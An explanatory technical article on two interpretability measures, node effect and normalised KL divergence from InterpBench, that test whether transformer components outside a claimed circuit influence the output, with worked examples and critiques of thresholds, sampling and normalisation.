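# Node effect and normalised KL divergence: testing whether components outside a claimed circuit influence a model's output

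## Circuits, interventions and the claim that the rest of the model is irrelevant

Node effect and normalised KL divergence measure how strongly a single component of a neural network influences the network's output. They come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. Researchers who claim to have found a circuit name a few components of a network and claim that these produce a certain behaviour, such as closing a bracket or picking the right name. They also assert, often without much comment, that the rest of the network plays no part in that behaviour, and the two measures test this second claim. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) introduced both measures, together with a collection of small networks whose circuits are known in advance.

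### Nodes and circuits in a transformer

The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors, and a final step converts the result into scores.

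*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers in a form that suits the study of circuits. Each layer has several attention heads, which work independently and in parallel to move information between token positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. Every head and MLP layer takes its input from a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is the original token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

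Because components share this sum, a claim that some of them are irrelevant needs a test. Whatever a head adds stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it, and any later component can read it. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream and never interact. But we can't tell from the architecture which heads do this, so finding out requires intervening on the network.

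Researchers who study circuits treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the connections through which one component affects another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers can choose how large a node is. In that paper, the nodes are mostly attention heads. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) uses individual neurons and single channels, and one of its circuits, which closes a quoted string in Python code, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Here a node is an attention head or an MLP layer unless stated otherwise, and a non-circuit node is one that the circuit claim leaves out.

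The standard example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, for a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues attribute this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which leaves 118 outside the circuit. The status of the MLP layers is less clear, because Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left the MLPs for later work.

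It matters in practice whether the nodes outside a circuit affect the model's output. Gao and colleagues traced a circuit that decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit estimates the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average and lead the model to close the list wrongly, and the complete model did make that mistake. Such a prediction holds for the whole model only if the remaining nodes neither correct the error nor add others.

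### The claimed algorithm as a high-level model

Wang and colleagues also state what the 26 heads compute, since a list of heads alone does not explain anything. The heads find all the names in the sentence so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Different groups of heads carry out different steps.

Such a statement of the algorithm, written as a small program with its own intermediate values, is the high-level model, and the transformer is the low-level model. An alignment assigns to each step of the program the node or nodes that supposedly carry it out. These aligned nodes make up the circuit. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which presents the general theory of such alignments, puts all the low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the program into a separate group and describes them as "forgotten".

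The program has to be more specific than the task. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, illustrate this with the sum *a* + *b* + *c*. One program adds *a* and *b* first and then adds *c*. Another could start with *b* and *c*, and a third could add all three numbers at once. These programs return the same answer on every input, so testing a trained network's outputs can't show which one it follows, and one has to change something inside the network to find out.

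### Interchange interventions

The test uses an interchange intervention, also known as resample ablation. The model runs on a base input, but one node's activation (the numbers that the node outputs) is replaced with the activation it has on a second input, called the source input.

1. Run the model on the source input and store the activation of the chosen node.
2. Run the model on the base input. When the computation reaches the chosen node, discard the activation that it produces there and insert the stored one.
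3. Let the rest of the computation continue from the altered state, and record the output.

Nothing before the chosen node changes. Later nodes receive its activation from the source input, along with activations from the base input, except where the inserted activation has changed them. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) write the result as IntInv(*M*, base, source, *V*), the output of model *M* on the base input when the variable *V* is set to the value it has on the source input. *V* may also be a set of several nodes. The node produces the inserted activation on the source input, but the model's combined activations may form a state that no single input would produce.

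The same operation works on the high-level model, because a program's intermediate values can also be swapped. For example, with the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (10, 20, 40), the program that starts with *a* + *b* has an intermediate value of 3 on the base and 30 on the source. Swapping in the source value gives 30 + 3 = 33. In the program that starts with *b* + *c*, the intermediate value on the source is 60, and the swap gives 1 + 60 = 61. The swap therefore distinguishes two programs that give the same output on every normal run. If a transformer node holds *a* + *b*, as somebody might claim, then replacing its activation on the base input with its activation on the source input should make the transformer output 33.

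### Two conditions for a correct circuit

Gupta and colleagues require two things of a network that correctly implements a circuit:

- When the same intervention replaces an aligned node in the network and the corresponding step in the high-level model, both give the same output.
- Non-circuit nodes do not affect the output.

Correct answers on ordinary inputs guarantee neither. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give a tiny network that answers all four possible inputs correctly but still fails the condition on aligned nodes. It takes two true-or-false inputs, coded as 1 and 0, and should output "true" only if both are true. Each node is supposed to carry one input, but also depends slightly on the other. The first node computes 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂, the second computes 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, and the network outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1. Suppose the base is (true, false), the source is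 (false, true), and the second node's value is replaced with its value on the source. The high-level model combines "true" with "true" and returns "true", but the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95 and returns "false". The network's output differs from the high-level model's in 6 of the 32 possible interventions on the two nodes.

One might hope that a network which passes all the interventions on its aligned nodes must have its whole computation in those nodes. That is not so, and a linear example is enough to show it. Gupta and colleagues use the target function 3*x* + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Here is a version with definite numbers. The network's output is *A* + *B* + *C*, where

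*A* = 3*x*, *B* = *x*, *C* = 2 − *x*.

The claimed circuit is *A* alone. According to the high-level model, the network computes 3*x* in *A* and then adds a fixed 2. The network's output is always correct, since 3*x* + *x* + 2 − *x* = 3*x* + 2. The table shows what happens on the base input *x* = 1 when we replace one node's activation at a time with its activation on the source input *x* = 4.

| Node replaced | *A* | *B* | *C* | Network's output | Output according to the circuit claim |
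|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| *A* | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| *B* | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| *C* | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 5 |

Replacing *A* gives exactly the predicted answer for any pair of inputs. With base *b* and source *s*, the output becomes 3*s* + *b* + 2 − *b* = 3*s* + 2, so the claim about *A* passes every test that involves *A*. But replacing *B* alone shifts the output by *s* − *b*, and replacing *C* alone shifts it by *b* − *s*. Both nodes carry the input, and the network is right only because their contributions cancel when both respond to the same *x*. Testing only the circuit would never reveal this, because *B* and *C* respond to the same input in all of those tests.

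The requirement that non-circuit nodes "do not affect" the output means only that the output must not depend on how those nodes vary with the input. Gupta and colleagues note that the nodes can still make a constant contribution. Suppose that *B* were always 0 and *C* always 2. An interchange intervention on *C* would replace 2 with 2 and change nothing, so *C* would pass, even though the network would give wrong answers without it.

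### Where the two measures come from

Gupta and colleagues encountered the problem while training transformers with known circuits, which they wanted for checking whether circuit-finding methods find the right circuits. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already developed interchange intervention training (IIT), which trains a network to follow a given program. IIT penalises the network whenever an intervention on an aligned node gives a different output from the program's, but it never intervenes on any other node. On a web page about the project, Gupta recalls warning Garriga-Alonso, a co-author, that the resulting models would be "leaky", and not being believed.

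Geiger, Wu and colleagues had given a reason to expect otherwise. They proved that if the training loss reaches zero, the high-level model is a "causal abstraction" of the network, meaning a faithful simplification of it. They equated this with constructive abstraction, a stricter notion that Beckers and Halpern defined in 2019. Gupta objects that constructive abstraction also covers interventions on nodes outside the circuit, and a loss of zero gives no information about those. Gupta's page includes a formal counterexample, written out by the AI model Claude, in which a network has two hidden units and zero loss, but intervening on the unit outside the circuit flips the output.

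The objection looks right. It also fits the definition that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later gave in their general theory. Under that definition, changing only "forgotten" variables corresponds to making no change in the high-level model, so the high-level result must stay the same. The proof holds for agreement on aligned nodes, which is what the training checks, but the 3*x* + 2 network shows how much that agreement can leave undetermined.

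In the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained for their main evaluation, the aligned nodes matched the program in every intervention on the validation data, which satisfied the condition on aligned nodes. For the condition on non-circuit nodes, they introduced node effect and normalised KL divergence, both measured with interchange interventions on one node at a time. Node effect is the share of base-source pairs for which the intervention makes the output differ from the correct label of the base input. Normalised KL divergence measures how far the output moves away from the correct label, as a fraction of how far it would move if the whole input were swapped. A non-circuit node should score close to zero on both. In the 3*x* + 2 network, *B* and *C* would each have a node effect of 100% over all pairs of different inputs, the same as *A*.

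## Node effect: counting how often the output changes

For a single pair of inputs, the node effect is either 0 or 1. Gupta and colleagues define it as follows:

effect(*V*, base, source) = 1 if IntInv(*M*, base, source, *V*) ≠ label(base), and 0 otherwise.

Here *V* is the node under test and label(base) is the correct answer for the base input. Averaging these zeros and ones over many pairs gives the node effect of *V*. The whole procedure has five steps:

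1. Choose a node.
2. Draw a base input and a source input at random from the task's dataset.
3. Carry out the interchange intervention on the node and record the output.
4. Compare the output with the correct label of the base input. Score 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for *n* pairs and take the average.

Gupta and colleagues say non-circuit nodes should have a "low" effect but set no numerical threshold. A circuit node should usually score high, but a high score does not confirm that the node behaves as the high-level model predicts. In the 3*x* + 2 network, replacing *A* changed the output from 5 to 14, as predicted, but the score would still have been 1 if the output had changed to 9 or 1,000.

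The number of forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) grows with the number of nodes tested. For each pair, one pass on the source input can store the activations of all nodes, but each node needs its own pass on the base input. Testing *K* nodes on *n* pairs takes *n*(*K* + 1) forward passes. Gupta and colleagues evaluated GPT-2 small on 10,000 samples of the IOI task. With 10,000 pairs, testing all 156 of the model's nodes (144 heads and 12 MLP layers) would take 1.57 million forward passes. Storing the ordinary base run as well saves almost half of the computation, because the intervened run can then start at the chosen node's layer.

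### When two outputs count as different

In a classification task, the model chooses one answer from a fixed set. An intervention counts as having an effect if it changes the model's top answer, even by a narrow margin. In a regression task, the model outputs a number, which almost any intervention will change slightly, so Gupta and colleagues count only differences of 0.05 or more.

This tolerance is absolute, so whether a shift counts as a change depends on the scale of the output. In the 3*x* + 2 network, for example, we can shrink the part that cancels, so that *A* = 3*x* as before, *B* = 0.01*x* and *C* = 2 − 0.01*x*. If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 4, replacing *B* shifts the output by at most 0.03, and its node effect is zero. With the same network and claimed circuit but inputs from 1 to 100, the shift is at least 0.05 in 91% of random pairs, and the node effect is 0.91.

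The choice of tolerance can greatly change the result, as it did for one InterpBench model whose task is to output, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of all its non-circuit nodes at once with their averages, a much harsher intervention than the one used to measure node effect. With a tolerance below 0.1, almost none of the outputs counted as correct. The share was 28.9% at a tolerance of 0.1, 84.1% at 0.25 and 98.9% at 0.5. Even the last figure is weak evidence that the outputs were accurate, because a fraction lies between 0 and 1, so an answer can be wrong by almost half the scale and still count as correct.

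A tolerance of 0.05 can also be too loose. At the thirtieth position of a sequence, one more x raises the fraction by 1/30, or about 0.033, so a node could make the model miscount by one token and still score zero.

This task also has an answer at every position, and the formula doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose an intervention always changes one of the ten answers in a sequence. The node effect is 10% if each position is scored separately, but 100% if the sequence is scored as a whole. Comparing node effects across papers therefore requires knowing which rule each paper used.

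### Changed outputs and wrong outputs

Gupta and colleagues describe node effect as the percentage of times that the model "changes its output" when they intervene on a node. However, their formula compares the new output with the correct label, not with the model's original output. Taken literally, it gives the model's error rate during the intervention. The first version of the paper, from July 2024, already contains both the description and the formula.

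For classification, the two readings agree whenever the unmodified model answers the base input correctly. They can disagree when it answers wrongly. If the intervention leaves the wrong answer unchanged, the output still differs from the label, so the formula counts an effect. If the intervention corrects the answer, the output has changed but the formula counts no effect.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gets 950 of 1,000 base inputs right. The table compares a node that has no effect on the output with one that changes 40 answers.

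| Node | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers made right | Answers still wrong | Effect by comparison with the label | Effect by comparison with the original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5% | 0% |
| Active | 20 | 20 | 30 | 5% | 4% |

The formula gives both nodes the same effect. An inert node always scores the model's ordinary error rate, which may not be zero. The two readings can never differ by more than that rate, so the problem is negligible for most of the InterpBench models. Even one of the less accurate models, which counts how many elements of a sequence are smaller than each element, has an accuracy of 99.964%.

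GPT-2 small is different because its node effects are very small. Gupta and colleagues report effects between 0.007 and 0.008 for the middle half of its non-circuit nodes. The model is 99.3% accurate on Wang and colleagues' IOI sentences, which is an error rate of 0.007. Many of these nodes may therefore have no effect on the answer, and their scores may just reflect the model's ordinary mistakes. That would explain why so many different nodes have nearly the same score. The two papers used different sets of sentences, so the match is only suggestive. Measuring the unmodified model's error rate on the 10,000 samples would show whether this explanation is right.

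In regression tasks, the readings can give different results even when the model's original output counts as correct. Suppose the label is 0.50, the tolerance is 0.05, and the model outputs 0.54. An intervention that moves the output to 0.56 shifts it by only 0.02, but this counts as an effect because the output is now 0.06 from the label. If the intervention moves the output to 0.46, the shift is 0.08, but the formula counts no effect because the output is still within 0.05 of the label.

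The better comparison depends on the claim. The label is the right standard for the claim that the model can do the task without a node's information. But Gupta and colleagues set out to test the condition that non-circuit nodes do not affect the output. They state this more strictly on the project's web page, where they write that the output "should be exactly the same" after an intervention on such a node. Testing this requires a comparison with the original output. That takes only one more forward pass per pair, so there is little reason not to report both comparisons.

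### Influence that the count misses

Even when the model makes no mistakes, a node with a node effect near zero can still matter. For example, a hypothetical spam classifier might compute a score, the log-odds that a message is spam, and answer "spam" if the score is positive and "not spam" otherwise.

- The claimed circuit responds to suspicious words. It adds 4 to the score if the message contains one and subtracts 4 otherwise.
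- A head outside the claimed circuit, *H*, responds to links. It adds 1.5 if the message contains a link and subtracts 1.5 otherwise. Four messages in five contain one.
- In one message out of 500, the suspicious word has an odd spelling. The circuit then adds only 1. All of these messages are spam and contain a link.

The model classifies every message correctly. The table shows what happens to spam messages with a link when the activation of *H* comes from another message.

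| Spelling in base message | Source message | Score before | Score after | Probability of spam before | Probability of spam after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | has a link | 5.5 | 5.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0 |
| ordinary | has no link | 5.5 | 2.5 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 0 |
| odd | has a link | 2.5 | 2.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 0 |
| odd | has no link | 2.5 | −0.5 | 92.4% | 37.8% | 1 |

Of 10,000 random pairs, about 3,200 combine a message that has a link with one that does not. The score moves by 3 points in each of these, but the answer changes in only about 4 of them. The node effect of *H* is therefore 0.0004, and most researchers would accept that *H* is irrelevant, even though the model needs it to catch oddly spelled spam.

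Node effect misses most of the influence because the answer has a wide margin. With an ordinary spelling, the circuit pushes the score so far from zero that a shift of 3 points cannot reverse the sign. Node effect treats a shift that almost changes the answer the same as no shift.

The choice of source inputs lowers the score further. About 20 of the 10,000 base messages have an odd spelling, but in 16 of those pairs the source message also contains a link, so the swap replaces "link" with "link" and cannot reveal an effect. For a node that carries only a yes-or-no feature, the share of informative pairs is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of inputs with the feature. If 5% of inputs have the feature, only 9.5% of pairs are informative, and even a node that alone determines the answer has a node effect of 0.095.

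Dilution makes it hard to say what counts as a low score. For circuit nodes, Gupta and colleagues can use the high-level model as a benchmark, because they expect each aligned node to have about the same effect as its counterpart in that model. They built most of these models with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program directly into a transformer. Dilution lowers the scores of a node and its counterpart similarly. Non-circuit nodes have no counterpart with a known influence. A researcher who suspects that a node carries a certain feature can instead choose source inputs in which that feature differs from the base input.

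Finally, oddly spelled messages are rare, so they contribute almost nothing to an average. Had we tested *H* only on those messages, with source messages that have no link, its node effect would have been 100%. Such inputs are harder to find when nobody knows in advance what sets them apart. One approach is to search for the inputs on which the circuit's behaviour differs most from the full model's, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* for three published circuits, including the one for IOI. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a study that ablated everything outside published circuits, found a lot of variation between individual inputs with every ablation method it tried. Single-node scores may vary less, but we can't tell from an average alone.

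### How much a score of zero proves

We estimate a node effect from a sample, so we can miss rare effects. Suppose that intervening on a node changes the answer in a share *p* of all possible pairs. The probability of seeing no change in *n* independent pairs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we see no change, the largest *p* that we can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

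| Independent pairs, none with a change | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Head *H* has a true rate of 0.04%, so a test with 1,000 pairs would find no change about two times out of three. We would need about 7,500 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

The bound applies to one node at a time. A circuit claim usually declares many nodes irrelevant, and with enough of them it becomes likely that at least one has a true rate above the bound but showed no changes in the sample by chance. For the 118 heads that Wang and colleagues left out of the IOI circuit, the bound must rise from 3/*n* to about 7.8/*n* to hold for all of them together with 95% confidence. If no head changes the answer on any of 10,000 pairs, each could still change up to 0.08% of answers.

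It also matters whether the pairs are independent. One can form 9,900 ordered pairs of different messages from 100 messages, but if none of the messages has an odd spelling, none of the pairs will expose *H*. So for effects that depend on rare base inputs, the relevant *n* is 100, the number of messages.

With 10,000 independent pairs, a node effect of 0.008 has a standard error of about 0.0009, so it is hard to distinguish from one of 0.007. But running every node on the same pairs makes comparisons between nodes more precise.

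### Strict interchange intervention accuracy

Gupta and colleagues tracked two measures while training their networks. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions on aligned nodes after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) is the share of interventions on nodes outside the circuit that leave the network's output unchanged.

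SIIA and node effect are two ways of reporting the same kind of test. If both use the same comparison and the test covers every non-circuit node equally often, SIIA is 1 minus the average node effect of those nodes. But SIIA gives one figure for the whole network rather than one per node, so it can obscure a single influential node. For example, if seven of eight non-circuit nodes have no effect and the eighth changes 0.8% of outputs, the average effect is 0.1% and SIIA is 99.9%.

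That figure would have been good enough for some of the networks that Gupta and colleagues added to InterpBench after their main evaluation. Co-author Iván Arcuschin (username iarcuschin) published the settings for ten of them in *Add new models*. These settings include strict accuracy among the validation metrics, set an early-stopping threshold of 99.9%, and keep the tolerance of 0.05. Most of the added networks have an SIIA above 99.9%, but one, which counts how often each token occurs in the input, has an SIIA of 99.623%.

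Gupta and colleagues held the 16 main networks built from Tracr programs to a higher standard, training them until both IIA and SIIA reached 100% on validation sets of roughly 4,000 to 24,000 inputs. Even so, one non-circuit node in the network that computes the fraction of x's had a node effect of 0.09.

Chance alone can hardly explain this if the validation tested the node thousands of times. But the validation could easily miss the node if each batch of inputs tested only one node, chosen at random. A set of 4,000 inputs makes eight batches of 512, so with eight non-circuit nodes, the probability that no batch tests a given node is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. Stopping the training as soon as SIIA reaches 100% would make such a miss more likely. The comparison rule could also be the cause, because this is a regression task, where comparing with the label and comparing with the original output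 can give different results. Gupta and colleagues revealed the node by also reporting the highest node effect among each network's non-circuit nodes.

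## Normalised KL divergence: measuring how far the output moves

Node effect depends only on whether the final answer is right. But a classifier gives every possible answer a probability, and these probabilities can shift a lot before the most probable answer changes. Normalised KL divergence measures that shift. It takes little extra computation, since it uses the same interchange interventions on the same pairs of inputs, plus the model's ordinary outputs on the base and the source.

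### The formula

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the possible answers *v*, it is

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log(*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero if and only if the two distributions are equal, as *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2023) notes. The order of the distributions matters. If *P* is a fair coin and *Q* lands heads 90% of the time, D(*P* ‖ *Q*) is 0.51 nats and D(*Q* ‖ *P*) is 0.37 nats.

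Gupta and colleagues combine three such divergences, all of them between an output of the model and the correct label of the base input:

- D_after uses the output after the interchange intervention on node *V*.
- D_clean uses the output of the ordinary run on the base input.
- D_source uses the output of the ordinary run on the source input.

The normalised KL divergence of *V* for this pair of inputs is

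*d* = (D_after − D_clean) / (D_source − D_clean).

The numerator is the increase in the output's KL divergence from the label when one node's activation is replaced, and the denominator is the increase when the whole input is replaced. A score of 0 means that replacing the node left the divergence unchanged, and a score of 1 means that it raised the divergence as much as replacing the whole input. Because the formula subtracts D_clean, a node with no influence scores 0 even on inputs that the model gets wrong, whereas its node effect on those inputs is 1.

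### A normalised rise in loss

In the InterpBench classification tasks, each question has one correct answer *y*. The label is then a distribution with probability 1 on *y* and 0 on everything else, and the sum has only one term left:

D(label ‖ output) = 1 × log(1 / *p*(*y*)) = −log *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. In the other direction, D(output ‖ label), every wrong answer contributes a term in which we divide by zero. Models of this kind give each answer at least a tiny probability, so the divergence is infinite for all three outputs and the formula has no value. Only the first direction is usable.

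Gupta and colleagues nevertheless write the model's output first and the label second. This may just be a habit of notation. PyTorch, the software library behind their models, has a KL function that takes the model's output first and the target second, yet computes D(target ‖ output). Anyone reproducing the scores should still check the code, because the other direction also works if one replaces the zeros in the label with a very small number, and it gives different scores. As that number shrinks, the score approaches (*p*_clean − *p*_after) / (*p*_clean − *p*_source), which compares falls in probability rather than in log probability. For the first example in the next table, this version would give 0.19 instead of 0.03.

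The quantity −log *p*(*y*) is also the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective for classifiers. So normalised KL divergence, with the label first, is a normalised rise in loss:

*d* = log(*p*_clean / *p*_after) / log(*p*_clean / *p*_source),

where each *p* is the probability of the base input's correct answer in the respective run. This ties the measure closely to how Gupta and colleagues trained their networks. They extended IIT to strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which also intervenes on non-circuit nodes and penalises the network if it then fails to give the base input's correct answer. For classification tasks, that penalty is the cross-entropy loss after the intervention, in other words D_after. A low score for the non-circuit nodes of such a network therefore shows that the training achieved its objective on new inputs. In a network that nobody trained this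 way, the same low score would be more of a discovery.

### Three cases

The two measures can disagree in either direction, and they can also both miss a change.

| Change in the output | *p*_clean | *p*_after | *p*_source | Rise in loss after intervention | Rise in loss after full swap | Normalised KL | Node effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer weakens | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.213 | 6.898 | 0.031 | 0 |
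| Near-tie tips over (two classes) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 3.932 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Only wrong answers change | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 | 4.500 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the probability of an error rises from 1% to 20%. Node effect does not detect this at all. Normalised KL does, but only as 3% of the effect of a full swap, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise.

The second case reverses the ranking. The model was almost undecided, so a shift of two percentage points changed its answer. The node effect is 1, the highest possible value for a pair, although the node changed the output far less than in the first case. The normalised KL of 0.01 better reflects the node's small influence here, but it doesn't show that the answer changed, which matters if somebody acts on the model's answers.

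In the third case, suppose there are three possible answers. The correct one stays at 90%, while one wrong answer falls from 8% to 1% and the other rises from 2% to 9%. The node affects the output, but neither measure can detect this because both cover only the correct answer. The change may not matter for the claim that the model performs the task without this node, but it is a counterexample to the stricter claim that the node does not affect the output.

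### The score depends on the network's confidence

The logarithm in the denominator has no upper limit. The less probability the model assigns to the base input's answer when it runs on the source input, the larger the denominator and the smaller the score. In the next table, the correct answer always starts at 99%, and only the source run differs.

| Probability of the base answer in the source run | Score if the intervention lowers 0.99 to 0.80 | Score if it lowers 0.99 to 0.50 |
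|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.298 |
| 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| 0.000001 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.010 | 0.033 |

With two classes, the model's answer is about to change when its probability falls to 0.50. If the source run is as confident as in the last row, a node can bring the model to that point with a score of only 0.033. This node would pass as irrelevant under a limit of 0.05, which might well have seemed reasonable.

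Confidence on the base input also distorts the score. If a two-class network has log-odds of +1 for the correct answer on the base input, +0.5 after the intervention and −1 on the source input, the score is 0.16. Multiplying all the log-odds by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged, and the intervention still removes half of its margin, but the score drops to 0.0007. The correct answer has a probability of almost 1 at log-odds of +10 and still has 99.3% at +5, so the loss hardly rises. In a very confident network, normalised KL therefore stays close to zero until the answer changes, much like node effect. Measuring the shift in log-odds would avoid this problem, because that shift is a quarter of the distance between base and source in both networks.

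This dependence helps to explain why Gupta and colleagues found a wider spread for normalised KL than for node effect across five randomly chosen classification tasks. They attribute the spread to optimising for accuracy without trying to match an expected distribution over labels. Their cross-entropy loss does reward confidence in the right answer, but they stopped training once the accuracy measures reached 100%, when one network may be barely sure of its answers and another almost certain. If the same answers change in both networks, node effect is the same for both, but normalised KL can differ by a factor of hundreds, as in the log-odds example.

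The Tracr models give an exact target for node effect but not for normalised KL. Tracr sets a model's weights so that the right label gets the highest probability, but it doesn't minimise any loss, so the probabilities themselves are partly arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues therefore look for a clear gap in normalised KL between circuit nodes and non-circuit nodes within each model.

### Pairs of inputs with the same correct answer

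A more serious problem arises when the base and the source have the same correct answer. The source run then also gives that answer a high probability, so swapping the whole input barely lowers the probability and the denominator is close to zero. Suppose the clean run gives the correct answer a probability of 99% and the intervention lowers this to 98%. If the source run gives it 98.5%, the score is 2.0. If the source run gives it 99.5%, the denominator is negative and the score is −2.0. If the source run gives it exactly 99%, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

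If a task has *k* possible answers and we draw both inputs at random, on average at least one pair in *k* will share an answer, which means at least half of all pairs for a two-class task. Gupta and colleagues include the labels of both inputs in their definition, but the formula uses only the base label and makes no exception for pairs whose labels agree.

The spam classifier from the discussion of node effect shows how much this can matter. Its claimed circuit responds to suspicious words, while head *H*, outside the circuit, responds to links, which appear in four out of five messages. We also assume that half of all messages are spam and that links are equally common in spam and in other messages, and we ignore the few oddly spelled messages. The pairs then fall into four groups.

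| Base and source | Share of pairs | Normalised KL of *H* |
|---|---|---|
| same label, both or neither with a link | 34% | undefined (0/0) |
| different labels, both or neither with a link | 34% | 0 |
| same label, only one with a link | 16% | 1 |
| different labels, only one with a link | 16% | −0.030 or 0.014 |

The score in the third group is exactly 1. If two spam messages differ only in whether they have a link, the link accounts for the entire difference between their outputs, and *H* carries all of it. But the outputs are 99.6% and 92.4%, so neither message comes close to getting the wrong label.

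Our conclusion about *H* depends on how we average these scores. The mean over all pairs with a defined score is 0.24, which makes *H* look fairly important. The mean over the pairs with different labels is −0.003. If we divide the sum of all the numerators by the sum of all the denominators, we get exactly 0, because *H* lowers the loss as often as it raises it, and by the same amounts. In a trained network, the scores in the first group would also be defined. The outputs for two such messages would differ slightly, so the score would be the ratio of two tiny numbers and could take almost any value. Small denominators may have contributed to the wide spread that Gupta and colleagues saw, in addition to the differences in confidence.

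Dividing once, at the end, is the safest of these options against extreme scores. Unlike node effect, it also corrects for uninformative pairs. For example, a node that alone determines the answer has a node effect of only 0.095 if it carries a feature that 5% of inputs have. In the pairs where replacing this node changes nothing, swapping the whole input also changes nothing, so the ratio of the two totals is 1, as it should be. Rises and falls can still cancel with this method. To address that, one could take absolute values in the numerator, or report the distribution of individual scores as well as their mean.

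### Scores below 0 and above 1

Negative scores can also occur with an ordinary denominator. If an intervention raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.90, and the source run gives that answer 0.001, the score is −0.018. The node had been lowering the probability of the correct answer on this input. *Proof of concept debugger for a small LLM* describes a similar effect for latents, the units that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a layer's activations. Removing some individual latents brought the model's output closer to its original output than keeping all of them did. The effect occurred with two kinds of ablation and seemed stronger than chance would explain. A negative score is as much a sign of influence as a positive one, so "close to zero" has to refer to the score's absolute value.

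The score exceeds 1 when changing one node moves the output further than changing every node. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.90 in the original run and 0.05 in the source run, perhaps because it is a plausible answer there too. If intervening on one node lowers the probability to 0.01, the score is 1.56. This can happen because the source run is a consistent computation on one real input, whereas after the intervention the later nodes combine activations from two inputs, and the result can be worse than either run.

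### Regression tasks

Gupta and colleagues report normalised KL only for classification tasks. A regression model doesn't output a probability distribution to compare with the label.

One could extend the measure by treating the output number as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed width. The KL divergence between two such curves is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, and the width cancels in the ratio. This gives a normalised rise in squared error, which would match the loss that Gupta and colleagues used to train their regression models. In the 3*x* + 2 network with base 1 and source 4, the correct output is 5 and the source run gives 14. Replacing *B* gives 8, so its score is 3² / 9² = 0.11. Node *C* gets the same score, and *A* gets 1. Node effect is 1 for all three, so the graded measure would add information, although squaring turns a shift of one third into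 a score of one ninth.

### Divergence from the model's own output

Many studies of circuits use the model's original output as the reference instead of the correct label. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who look for the inputs on which a circuit does worst, compute D(full model's output ‖ circuit's output) without normalising it. We can do the same for a single node by replacing the circuit's output with the output after the intervention. This divergence takes all possible answers into account and can't be negative, so effects on different inputs don't cancel when we average them. For head *H*, whose rises and falls in loss cancelled exactly, the divergence averages 0.034 nats over all pairs.

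*Circuit Compositions* (2024) compares tasks using a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL, because KL has no upper bound. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of two KL divergences, one from each distribution to the average of both. It never exceeds log 2, so dividing by log 2 gives a scale from 0 to 1 without a source run. The next table applies both alternatives to the three earlier cases, assuming the first has two classes.

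| Change in the output | Node effect | Normalised KL | KL from the original output (nats) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer weakens | 0 | 0.031 | 0.181 | 0.083 |
| Near-tie tips over | 1 | 0.010 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Only wrong answers change | 0 | 0 | 0.136 | 0.040 |

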